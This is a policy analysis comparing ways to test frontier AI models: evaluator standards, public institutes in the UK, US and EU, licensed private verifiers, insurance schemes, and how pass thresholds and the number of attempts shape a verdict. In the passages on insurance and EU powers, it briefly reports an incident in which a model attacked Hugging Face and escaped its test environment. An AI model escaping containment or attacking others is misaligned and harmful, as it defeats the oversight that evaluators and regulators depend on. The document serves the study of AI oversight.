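Supporters of a common standard reply that adoption has already begun. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to early adopters of AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, among other things. But those adopters, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, are all evaluators. Their adoption is useful evidence that evaluators can work under the standard. It is much weaker evidence that reluctant developers will accept it, because a developer that works with these evaluators may have to accept the standard's terms but can also hire a less strict one.

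In the longer term, voluntary practice can prepare the way for law. The signatories want conditions like theirs "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for fields such as health and defence. Insurers could add pressure by offering better terms to businesses that use audited models. After several years' experience of what works, legislators could then require audits from every company above some threshold.

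History offers some support for this sequence. Aviation industry leaders championed the 1926 American law that made certification mandatory, because they thought air travel couldn't prosper without federal safety standards. But American regulators gained the power to approve drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Compulsory AI audits may not require a disaster first, since Illinois has already mandated annual audits for large frontier developers.

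A legal requirement can also be too weak to matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The same could happen with frontier AI. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy without specifying how strict it must be, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak policy.

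Evaluators also have a financial interest in the rules, since they earn more if the rules require more auditing, and strict accreditation could keep out cheaper competitors. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with AVERI's Brundage. These interests don't make the proposals wrong. Many of the conditions restrict evaluators as well as developers, and the letter's signatories include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

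The planned overseer would deal with this conflict better than relying on good intentions would, because its board would include people from outside the trade and a government would approve its standards. But until a legislature creates it, evaluators will largely be setting their own rules, which they object to developers doing.

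## The case for public authorities as testers and supervisors

Governments already make rules that bind whole industries, and supporters of public testing want them to examine AI models as well. A public institute has no products or clients, so it can publish results that embarrass a developer without losing business. A legislature can give it the right to demand access, which would let it run the same test on every company's models, whereas a private evaluator can test only the models of companies that give it access. A public institute's staff also answer, through ministers and elections, to the people who would suffer if a model helped someone start an epidemic, while the staff of METR, a private evaluator, answer to its board.

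Another reason, which AISI gives in its post on early lessons, is that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them. For example, if a terrorist group had once tried to make a nerve agent and failed at one step of the chemistry, a tester who knew this could check whether a model helps with that step. A government is unlikely to share that information with a nonprofit.

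Of the three public bodies that matter most for frontier AI, only the EU's can currently force a developer to cooperate.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a taxpayer-funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily let it test models before release, so it depends on them for which version it tests and how long it has.

Testing can take AISI a long time. Before it was renamed, it described a process with three tiers. Automated tests come first and take one or two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two attacking the model by hand and trying to draw out its full abilities. A large jump in ability calls for several more weeks of work by outside specialists and, in some cases, experiments that compare people using the model with people using an ordinary internet search. A model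 that raised concerns at every stage could therefore need well over a month of testing, whereas SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5.

AISI called this system an ideal that it was still working towards. It also thought the science was too young for any independent test to certify a model as safe, and that tests were more useful for pushing developers to make their best efforts. Public testers face the same limits as private ones. If nobody knows how to draw out everything a model can do, both will miss some of its abilities.

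### The American centre and the June 2026 executive order

The American body, CAISI, has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the executive order that preceded the change, which required the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISSI's access also rests on agreements with developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

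Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has its own tests. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the institute would grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, which should serve the same purpose as SecureBio's private questions.

The larger change came on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for government testing. He had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

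*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs national security and other agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps select these partners.

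Under the order, the government's access of up to 30 days comes before the trusted partners' access. Some coverage, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), described the 30 days as coming before release to the public, so the government may see a model earlier than that coverage suggests. A developer that offered three days, or none, would still comply with the order, which expressly creates no licence or permit for releasing a model.

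The order is also narrow. Its classified process covers cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model for that reason. It never mentions CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role.

The public can't judge how well the White House's voluntary testing framework works. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still secret in September. The government had cleared GPT-5.6 Sol more than five weeks before the framework was final, and it is unclear what standard the model had to meet.

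### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the office evaluate a general-purpose model if it suspects a company is breaking the Act and the documents it demanded don't settle the matter. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely and do serious harm. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

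The Future of Life Institute reviewed the draft rules on access in April. The Commission adopted them on 20 July, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

For example, the Act's scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, might send the AI Office a formal alert that a new model can break into the control systems of power grids. The Office would consult the board of national representatives and could question the company about its tests and safeguards. If that weren't enough, the Commission would appoint experts and issue a decision specifying the access it wants and a deadline.

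Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), as in the draft, such a decision can cover weights and employee-level access, and also the infrastructure that hosts the model. Examiners can inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the examiners do, so that the company can't learn the test and adjust the model to it.

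A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. No private evaluator has comparable powers to fine a company or block its model.

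In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to state explicitly that it can examine a model with its safeguards removed. The final text doesn't include this statement, though the right to employee-level access would presumably cover any version that staff can use.

Models that a company keeps to itself are harder to supervise, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that some models may still fall under the Act even if the company never releases them. If the courts disagree, the AI Office might be unable to examine a model like those that attacked Hugging Face until its developer decided to sell it.

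### Outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice

The AI Office won't test every model itself. The code of practice leaves much of the outside testing to evaluators that developers choose. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter requires developers to use qualified, independent outsiders to test for systemic risks, in addition to the developers' own tests.

A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. It can also do so if it started looking for evaluators early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

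The European think tank interface had recommended exempting a company only if a four-week search turned up no qualified assessor. The exception for safe models goes further. It also lets the company make the first comparison between the old model and the new one, a weakness it shares with the Frontier Model Forum's approach. The AI Office can challenge the comparison, but only if it notices the problem.

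Officials are still working out which outside evaluators count as qualified and independent. The AI Office wants a system for scoring them. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026, and published a report on the workshop in October. The European Commission says evaluators should know both the relevant field, such as virology, and how to test a model, and should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. Those criteria will be hard to write, because most of these evaluators will be taking either the developer's money or its computing power.

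The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop made clear that this scoring system would not apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. For those experts, the July regulation requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests, and a developer can object to an appointment.

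The AI Office has since turned to embedded evaluations. Its November *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators, and on what grounds a developer might redact their reports.

### Dependence on developers' goodwill

A public tester without legal powers depends on developers' goodwill as much as METR or Apollo Research does. AISI, for example, could not require a proper test of GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

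Compulsory powers remove most of this objection. The Commission can choose the version and set the deadline, and it doesn't need a developer's goodwill to get another model next year. But the powers are only four months old, and they help only if the Commission has enough people who know how to work with model weights. Brundage and colleagues' doubts about government hiring apply here too. The Commission can bring in outside experts, but it will compete with developers and private evaluators for them.

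The United States could move further away from mandatory testing. Insurance Journal reported in June 2026 that a draft bill from two House members, one from each party, would stop states from requiring companies to test models before release. Since federal testing is voluntary, no US law would then require a developer to test a model before releasing it. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to protect people from AI.

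Even full access doesn't give a public body control over the criteria. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms depend partly on the companies' definitions. A developer decides what "safe" means for its model and when it has tested enough, and doesn't have to disclose that it made these choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. This would help officials see how developers make these choices, but developers would still make them.

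### Staff who come from developers

People who know how to test frontier models often learned by building them. A public institute that hires them may end up with examiners who think like the AI companies they came from, have friends there, or hope to go back.

Because so few people are qualified, Uuk proposes that until August 2028 experts should be able to come straight from a developer to evaluate models for the Commission, as long as they have no current ties. Stricter rules on past ties would follow. He would also bar experts from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after an evaluation.

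This seems sensible, because an examiner who recently helped train a model at OpenAI will know where to look for problems but is probably most likely to be biased when examining OpenAI's own models. The Commission could assign that person another company's model. Compulsory access doesn't solve the hiring problem and may make it worse, since a body that can demand a company's weights needs more people who understand them.

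### Political direction

Events in the United States this year have made the objection that public testers serve their political masters much more concrete. The centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

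Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it needs. Nobody has shown that the White House ordered the centre to stop publishing or changed a result. But outsiders cannot rule out either possibility, so the centre now appears much less independent, whether or not it is.

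The executive order's testing scheme has a related weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the government's money rather than developers'. They would therefore be a better defence against technical errors than against political pressure.

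Compulsory powers don't remove this objection either, and they make it more serious. A president who could block any model could hold up a company that had criticised him, or wave through one that had supported him. Europe's rules offer some protection against such abuse. Before the Commission fines a company, it must give the company its preliminary findings, at least 21 days to answer them, and access to the evidence. These safeguards mainly protect companies from unfair treatment, and would do less for the public if the Commission decided, perhaps during a trade dispute, not to investigate a company.

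### A government that wants its own companies to win

The US government is open about its interest in the outcome. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." Soon after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). An honest report that the best American model is unsafe would be bad news for this policy as well as for the developer.

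The government is also a customer. The June order directs officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. So a public tester, though it has nothing to sell, may work for a government that is eager to buy the models it tests. Under the definitions used in product certification, American government testing therefore looks closer to second-party than third-party.

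Supporters can reply that a government with a stake in AI still has good reasons to look for flaws in it. A cyberattack by an American model on American hospitals would hurt the country and probably set back its AI industry. A government that buys AI also wants to know whether it works. These are strong reasons to test carefully, but much weaker reasons to publish the results. The NSA could learn that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers, tell the developer, and keep the finding secret for its own reasons.

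It is safer to have several governments test the same models. The UK and the EU have less to lose if an American company looks bad, and they answer to different voters. If the American centre stays silent about a dangerous model, AISI or the AI Office could still report on it. AISI can do that only for models that developers choose to show it, so the EU is the most dependable check. But Uuk complained that the draft European rules didn't require even a summary of an evaluation to be published, and the final regulation doesn't appear to have added that requirement.

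## The case for licensed private verifiers, and the case for insurers instead

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance, has proposed "regulatory markets", which would combine a government's legal power with private evaluators' skill. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early statement of the idea, starts from the view that companies racing each other won't all slow down by choice, so regulation has to make them.

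### How a regulatory market works

Suppose a government decides that no AI model may give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon. In a regulatory market, officials would set that outcome but wouldn't specify which questions to ask the model or what score is too high.

Private organisations would then apply for licences, and officials would check whether each applicant's methods could show that a model meets the required outcome. Every developer would have to hire and pay one of the licensed verifiers. The verifier would set the detailed technical requirements, test the model against them, and either certify it or refuse. A developer that found one verifier slow or expensive could switch to another, and supporters expect this competition to produce better and cheaper tests. The government would monitor the verifiers and revoke the licence of any that passed dangerous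 models.

Most American bills call these verifiers independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Weil (2026) summarizes the case for them in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* before arguing against it. Supporters, like Brundage and colleagues, doubt that governments can keep up with frontier AI. They expect private verifiers to set better technical standards and revise them sooner, because these verifiers are closer to the technology and compete with each other.

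The auditors that Brundage and colleagues want would also work under public supervision, but they would follow standards that apply to the whole profession, whereas verifiers in a regulatory market compete partly on their standards.

The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it, developers could seek a certificate from a licensed private body, and those that earned one would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers did with their models. This gives developers a reason to take part, but it takes away a remedy from people who get hurt.

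A later paper on the idea, *Regulatory Markets*, has one author at Johns Hopkins University and another at Anthropic. The proposal therefore has at least one supporter at a company it would regulate.

### Fathom's case for verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit, does much of the campaigning for IVOs. It turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's IVO bill. Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, wrote a commentary with Hadfield in August, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026).

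Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes its case mainly from the point of view of organisations that buy AI. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which evaluators are able to do the work. A large company that wants an evaluation calls one of a handful of well-known evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence said she always has to help the client define a good result, because no clear standards exist. As a result, buyers can't compare one firm's results with another's.

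Fathom wants codes of conduct on independence, shared standards of practice, and accreditation for evaluators and their employers. It also wants the law to settle who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later does harm. Until then, evaluators face risks they can't estimate, and some will stay out of the market.

The main precedents are financial auditing and product testing. Before the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check what companies claimed about their finances. In product testing, shoppers can look for the mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private certifier, on a toaster. Fathom admits that these comparisons have limits. Unlike a toaster, a model can change the week after it passes a test, because its developer can update it.

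This is a persuasive case for accreditation, but it is less convincing on whether an accredited verifier would be strict with the company paying it. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, conceded to Fathom that people will always suspect bias when the client pays, and he relies on accreditors to keep audit firms honest. So the argument depends heavily on how well the verifiers are supervised.

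### What American laws and bills require

Four states have passed laws on third-party verification, and several other proposals are pending. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists them as of October. Virginia's HB 797, from April, only calls for a state commission to study whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be useful. The table compares the others that have reached a legislature.

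| Law or bill | Status | Is verification compulsory? | Who sets the criteria? | Who picks the verifier? | How does it protect independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | No | A state agency sets criteria for verifiers, who propose their own metrics | The company, if it wants one | No dependence on the company's management or operations; no pay tied to results |
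| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | It sets rules for auditors, not for AI systems | It leaves this open | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no job negotiations during an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | The statute and the developer's own safety framework | The developer | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; no pay tied to results |
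| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | No | The state | The company, from up to five approved verifiers | The state's consumer protection department approves each verifier |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | No | The verifier chooses which risks to assess | The company | Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry or lose their licence |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Bill, July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for the largest developers | Federal standards that the bill asks CAISI to develop | The developer | Verifiers need a licence from the Department of Commerce |

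No American law yet includes all of Hadfield's model. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't license the auditors or specify how safe a model must be. California and Connecticut approve verifiers but don't require anyone to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act, still a bill, would combine mandatory verification with licensing.

California's SB 813 became much narrower before it was enacted. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a 2025 version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to write safety standards and certify models. According to Weil, developers that met the standards would have received protection from liability. A later version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would instead have created a state commission to write standards.

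The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has neither the shield nor the commission. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what an organisation has to show to qualify as an IVO. Applicants submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers' employees will have a say in who may verify their employers. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that a company was audited is relevant but doesn't decide the case. Connecticut also gives verified companies some help in court. Such help may be the main reason for a company to volunteer in either state.

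AB 1405 became law on the same day. From 2029, auditors must register before selling the AI audits it covers, and the public can report auditors' misconduct to the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids this only during the audit. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft and, Citizen Portal reports, warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. The Chamber represents businesses that would rather avoid new rules, but its concern is valid because buyers learn who auditors are from registration, and much less about their competence.

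The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the strongest requirement. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The act bars an auditor with a financial interest in the developer but lets the developer pay for the audit. An audit firm that owned the developer's shares would clearly have to refuse the work, but one that earned most of its income from auditing that developer probably wouldn't, although it could have more to lose from an unfavourable report.

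In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack auditing experience. It adds that fines can't exceed $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest developers covered by the audit rule, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. Developers also had some influence on the bill's text. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others.

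In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act follows a June draft called the Great American AI Act. This appears to be the same draft that would have stopped states from requiring tests before release. It outlined audits every six months by CAISI-licensed verifiers, rather than a test before each release. It would also have protected verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Such protection would make it easier to recruit verifiers, as Fathom wants, but it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing a verifier that was merely careless.

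Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would not need a licence. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" could exclude alarming results. If an evaluator found that a model raised the yearly chance of a deadly man-made epidemic from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a court might well decide that the risk was not imminent. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

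### Why developers might choose lenient verifiers

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks competition between verifiers would make them less strict, because verifiers want repeat business and developers decide whether they get it. He compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop around for a credit-rating agency that would rate them well. A liability shield would make things worse, because the developer would do whatever earned the certificate and ignore other cheap ways of reducing risk.

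Developers could get lenient verdicts even if every verifier were honest. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a particular dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try them one after another has about a 67% chance of finding one that passes it. A law could reduce this problem by making developers disclose every failed attempt.

Supporters of IVOs answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that officials could do this only if they could second-guess technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. A government with that ability would have much less need for private verifiers. Weil's reply has some force in the United States, where Congress may give the work on standards to CAISI, which has a small budget and no permanent leader.

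But checking some of the work is easier than doing all of it. A small office of experts could repeat one verification in twenty, chosen at random, and punish verifiers whose results it couldn't reproduce. A legislature could also keep the licences but stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an administrator should assign the verifiers and pay them from a pooled fund. Verifiers would then compete for the administrator's approval, which is probably healthier than competing for developers' business.

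### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would rather give the job to insurers. He thinks UL's history supports his proposal more than Fathom's. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for the tests now, but the people a toaster might electrocute are mostly the people who buy it, so buyers want serious tests. Much of the danger from frontier AI, however, falls on people who never bought it. For example, a rogue model could attack the systems of a company that isn't the developer's customer.

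Under Weil's plan, the law would require each frontier developer to carry at least a minimum amount of liability insurance. An insurer would examine the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and set a price based on things it could observe before anything went wrong, such as the results of safety tests and how widely people use the model. The insurer could make cover conditional on the developer fixing problems. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A big change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger another assessment. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, but they wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe.

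An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. Weil's favourite example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Car insurers fund it to rate cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, because insurers pay when a driver hits one.

Insurers may also pay for safety work that benefits everyone. LawAI, the institute where Weil is a fellow, gives the example of fireproofing, which protects the neighbours as well as the owner. An insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to count the neighbours' benefit, while a homeowner doesn't. Similarly, an insurer that covers several AI developers might fund research on containing dangerous models, even if no single developer would pay for it.

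The plan is attractive because insurers would lose money if they were too lenient, whereas nobody does now. METR and similar organisations would still have plenty of work, since they could do the testing for the insurer instead of the developer.

### Losses larger than an insurer's capital

The amount of cover limits how much insurance can change a company's decisions. Take the invented $200 billion company from the discussion of developer-led testing. A delay that cut the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points would have cost it $500 million but was worth only $200 million to its owners. Now suppose the law makes it carry $100 billion of insurance on top of its own assets. A careful insurer would charge about $100 million more if the company skipped the delay. Waiting would then be worth $300 million to the owners, still less than the $500 million it would cost. They would need $300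 billion of cover to break even on the delay.

Weil accepts that private capital can't cover the worst cases. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. For risks of that size, he writes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. An insurer that covers at most $10 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

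He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement, under which an accident at any licensed reactor can leave the operators of all of them owing money. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would encourage AI companies to watch one another and share safety technology, and perhaps to set up mutual insurance as large law firms have done. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another source of money, the catastrophe bond. Investors put up cash, earn regular payments, and lose the cash if a defined disaster happens.

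Trout (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, with a compulsory scheme for developers of models above a certain size. The government would charge each developer according to the risk it creates. But to set those charges, officials would have to judge how dangerous each developer is, which the insurance plan was meant to spare them. Trout also notes that governments can't pay for existential catastrophes either, since nobody would be alive to make a claim.

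Weil's best reply is that precautions against insurable harms often help prevent catastrophes too. The attack on Hugging Face involved weakened safeguards and a model that escaped its test environment, and a much worse incident might begin the same way. This is plausible for theft of model weights and loss of control, where small failures are likely to come before large ones, but less so for biological weapons. A model might never cause a small claim for biological harm before someone used it to start an epidemic, so an insurer would have little reason to spend money on that danger.

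### Exclusions and scarce claims data

Some insurers want less exposure to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology is too much of a black box.

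Weil points out that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's now cover losses from chatbots' errors. These policies show that insurers will cover AI risks at some price, but they are much smaller than the ones he has in mind, so they don't show that insurers would cover a frontier developer. A law requiring developers to buy insurance wouldn't oblige anyone to sell it, and if no insurer offered the minimum cover, the legislature would have to stop frontier development, lower the minimum, or provide the insurance itself. Weil is comfortable with unaffordable premiums slowing developers down, but a government that wants its own companies to win might not be.

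Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, and frontier AI has hardly any. Weil answers that insurers have often started without them, covering satellite launches before any satellites had failed and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge more when they have little evidence, which would reward developers that let outsiders look closely. But the nuclear example is weaker than it sounds, because the 1957 Price-Anderson Act capped the nuclear industry's liability and committed public money to cover large losses.

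Cyber insurance, another of Weil's examples, is a mixed precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that this market took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then never developed the means of checking that would have let insurers make their customers safer instead of just charging them for being unsafe. CSIS sees the same difficulty with businesses that use AI, since an insurer often can't tell which models a customer is running or whether its claimed safeguards exist. An insurer of frontier developers could demand better access as a condition of cover, but a rival could win the business by asking fewer questions. If serious claims are rare, that rival might collect premiums for many years before finding out that it had charged too little. For such risks, developers could choose a lenient insurer much as they could choose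 a lenient verifier.

Insurance therefore looks most useful for harms that are fairly common and have a clear victim, such as damage by an AI agent to a company's systems. Claims would soon show which insurers had judged the risk badly. For rare catastrophes, someone who doesn't depend on the developer's business still has to examine the model.

### Whom verification serves

Kalkar and colleagues object to nearly all of these schemes for a different reason: they think legislators have paid too much attention to frontier companies and catastrophic risk, and too little to the organisations that use AI and the people it affects. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. A certificate that the underlying model won't help anyone build a weapon is little help to a hospital or school choosing an AI product.

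They propose verifying a particular use of a particular system instead. An employer might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check. A finding about that screening would not apply to another employer's tool or to a later version of the model. The verifier of an AI tutor would need to know about education as well as AI, and would report to schools and parents in a form they could use.

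The paper acknowledges that its criticism fits some laws better than others. The Illinois and federal measures address catastrophic risks from frontier models, while Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems more broadly and California's SB 813 covers both systems and models. Several of the paper's authors, including Chowdhury, also work for organisations that evaluate AI for businesses, and would probably gain from a wider mandate.

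One defense of the narrower focus is that a hospital can refuse to buy a bad product, while the victims of an epidemic have no such choice. That argument works when the buyer is also the person at risk, but a job applicant never chose the screening tool and may not know it exists. The employer has little reason to check whether the tool rejects good candidates unfairly, just as a developer's customers have little reason to worry about attacks on other people.

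The wider plan would be expensive to set up because it calls for a body to approve verifiers, an administrator for the money, certifiers for individual evaluators, institutions to check the test methods, and an authority to settle disputes. Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of these don't exist yet, and they would phase in requirements as reliable methods appear. They also want verifiers to be able to report that they have too little evidence to judge, so that a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

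Even a check on one organisation's use of AI may need the developer's help. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about the software it used. When the state's auditor general asked for that data, the agency failed to provide complete data on time, which delayed later audits. They therefore want the law to make developers share information with whoever verifies a system built on their models. An employer or a school usually can't get that information on its own.

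## Who writes the guidelines and sets the pass mark

A verifier that gets all the data it asks for still needs a standard for which results are acceptable. Somebody has to set that standard, and their choice can determine the verdict before anyone runs a test.

### The choices inside a guideline

Suppose a company worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It first decides to put biological weapons on its list of risks. It then picks a test, perhaps a set of questions about problems in a virology laboratory. It decides how hard to try to get good answers out of the model. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts. The company also sets a threshold, the score above which it will treat the model as dangerous. Finally, it decides what to do if the model crosses the threshold, which could range from writing an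 internal memo to cancelling the release.

One lenient choice can cancel out several strict ones. Even a low threshold, such as 20%, does little if the questions are so hard that a dangerous model would score 15%, or if a model that scores 25% goes on sale anyway with a slightly better filter.

The choice of which risks to test for is the easiest to overlook, because a risk that nobody tests for never produces a bad test result. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. It may have had good reasons, but after that no finding about persuasion could put a model over a threshold in that framework.

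### How the number of attempts can reverse a verdict

Whether a model passes can depend heavily on elicitation, including how many attempts the evaluator allows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, and the guideline sets a threshold of 50%. An evaluator who allows one attempt measures a success rate of 10%, so the model passes. Another evaluator allows ten attempts and counts the task as done if any of them works. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so the same model fails.

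The verdict changes between the sixth attempt (47%) and the seventh (52%), so a guideline needs to specify both the threshold and the number of attempts to set a pass mark.

The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on who might misuse the model. A hacker may be able to try ten break-ins in an afternoon and see at once which one worked, so ten attempts is realistic and possibly too few. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus might need months and scarce materials to discover that the instructions were wrong, so one or two attempts would be a fairer test of that danger.

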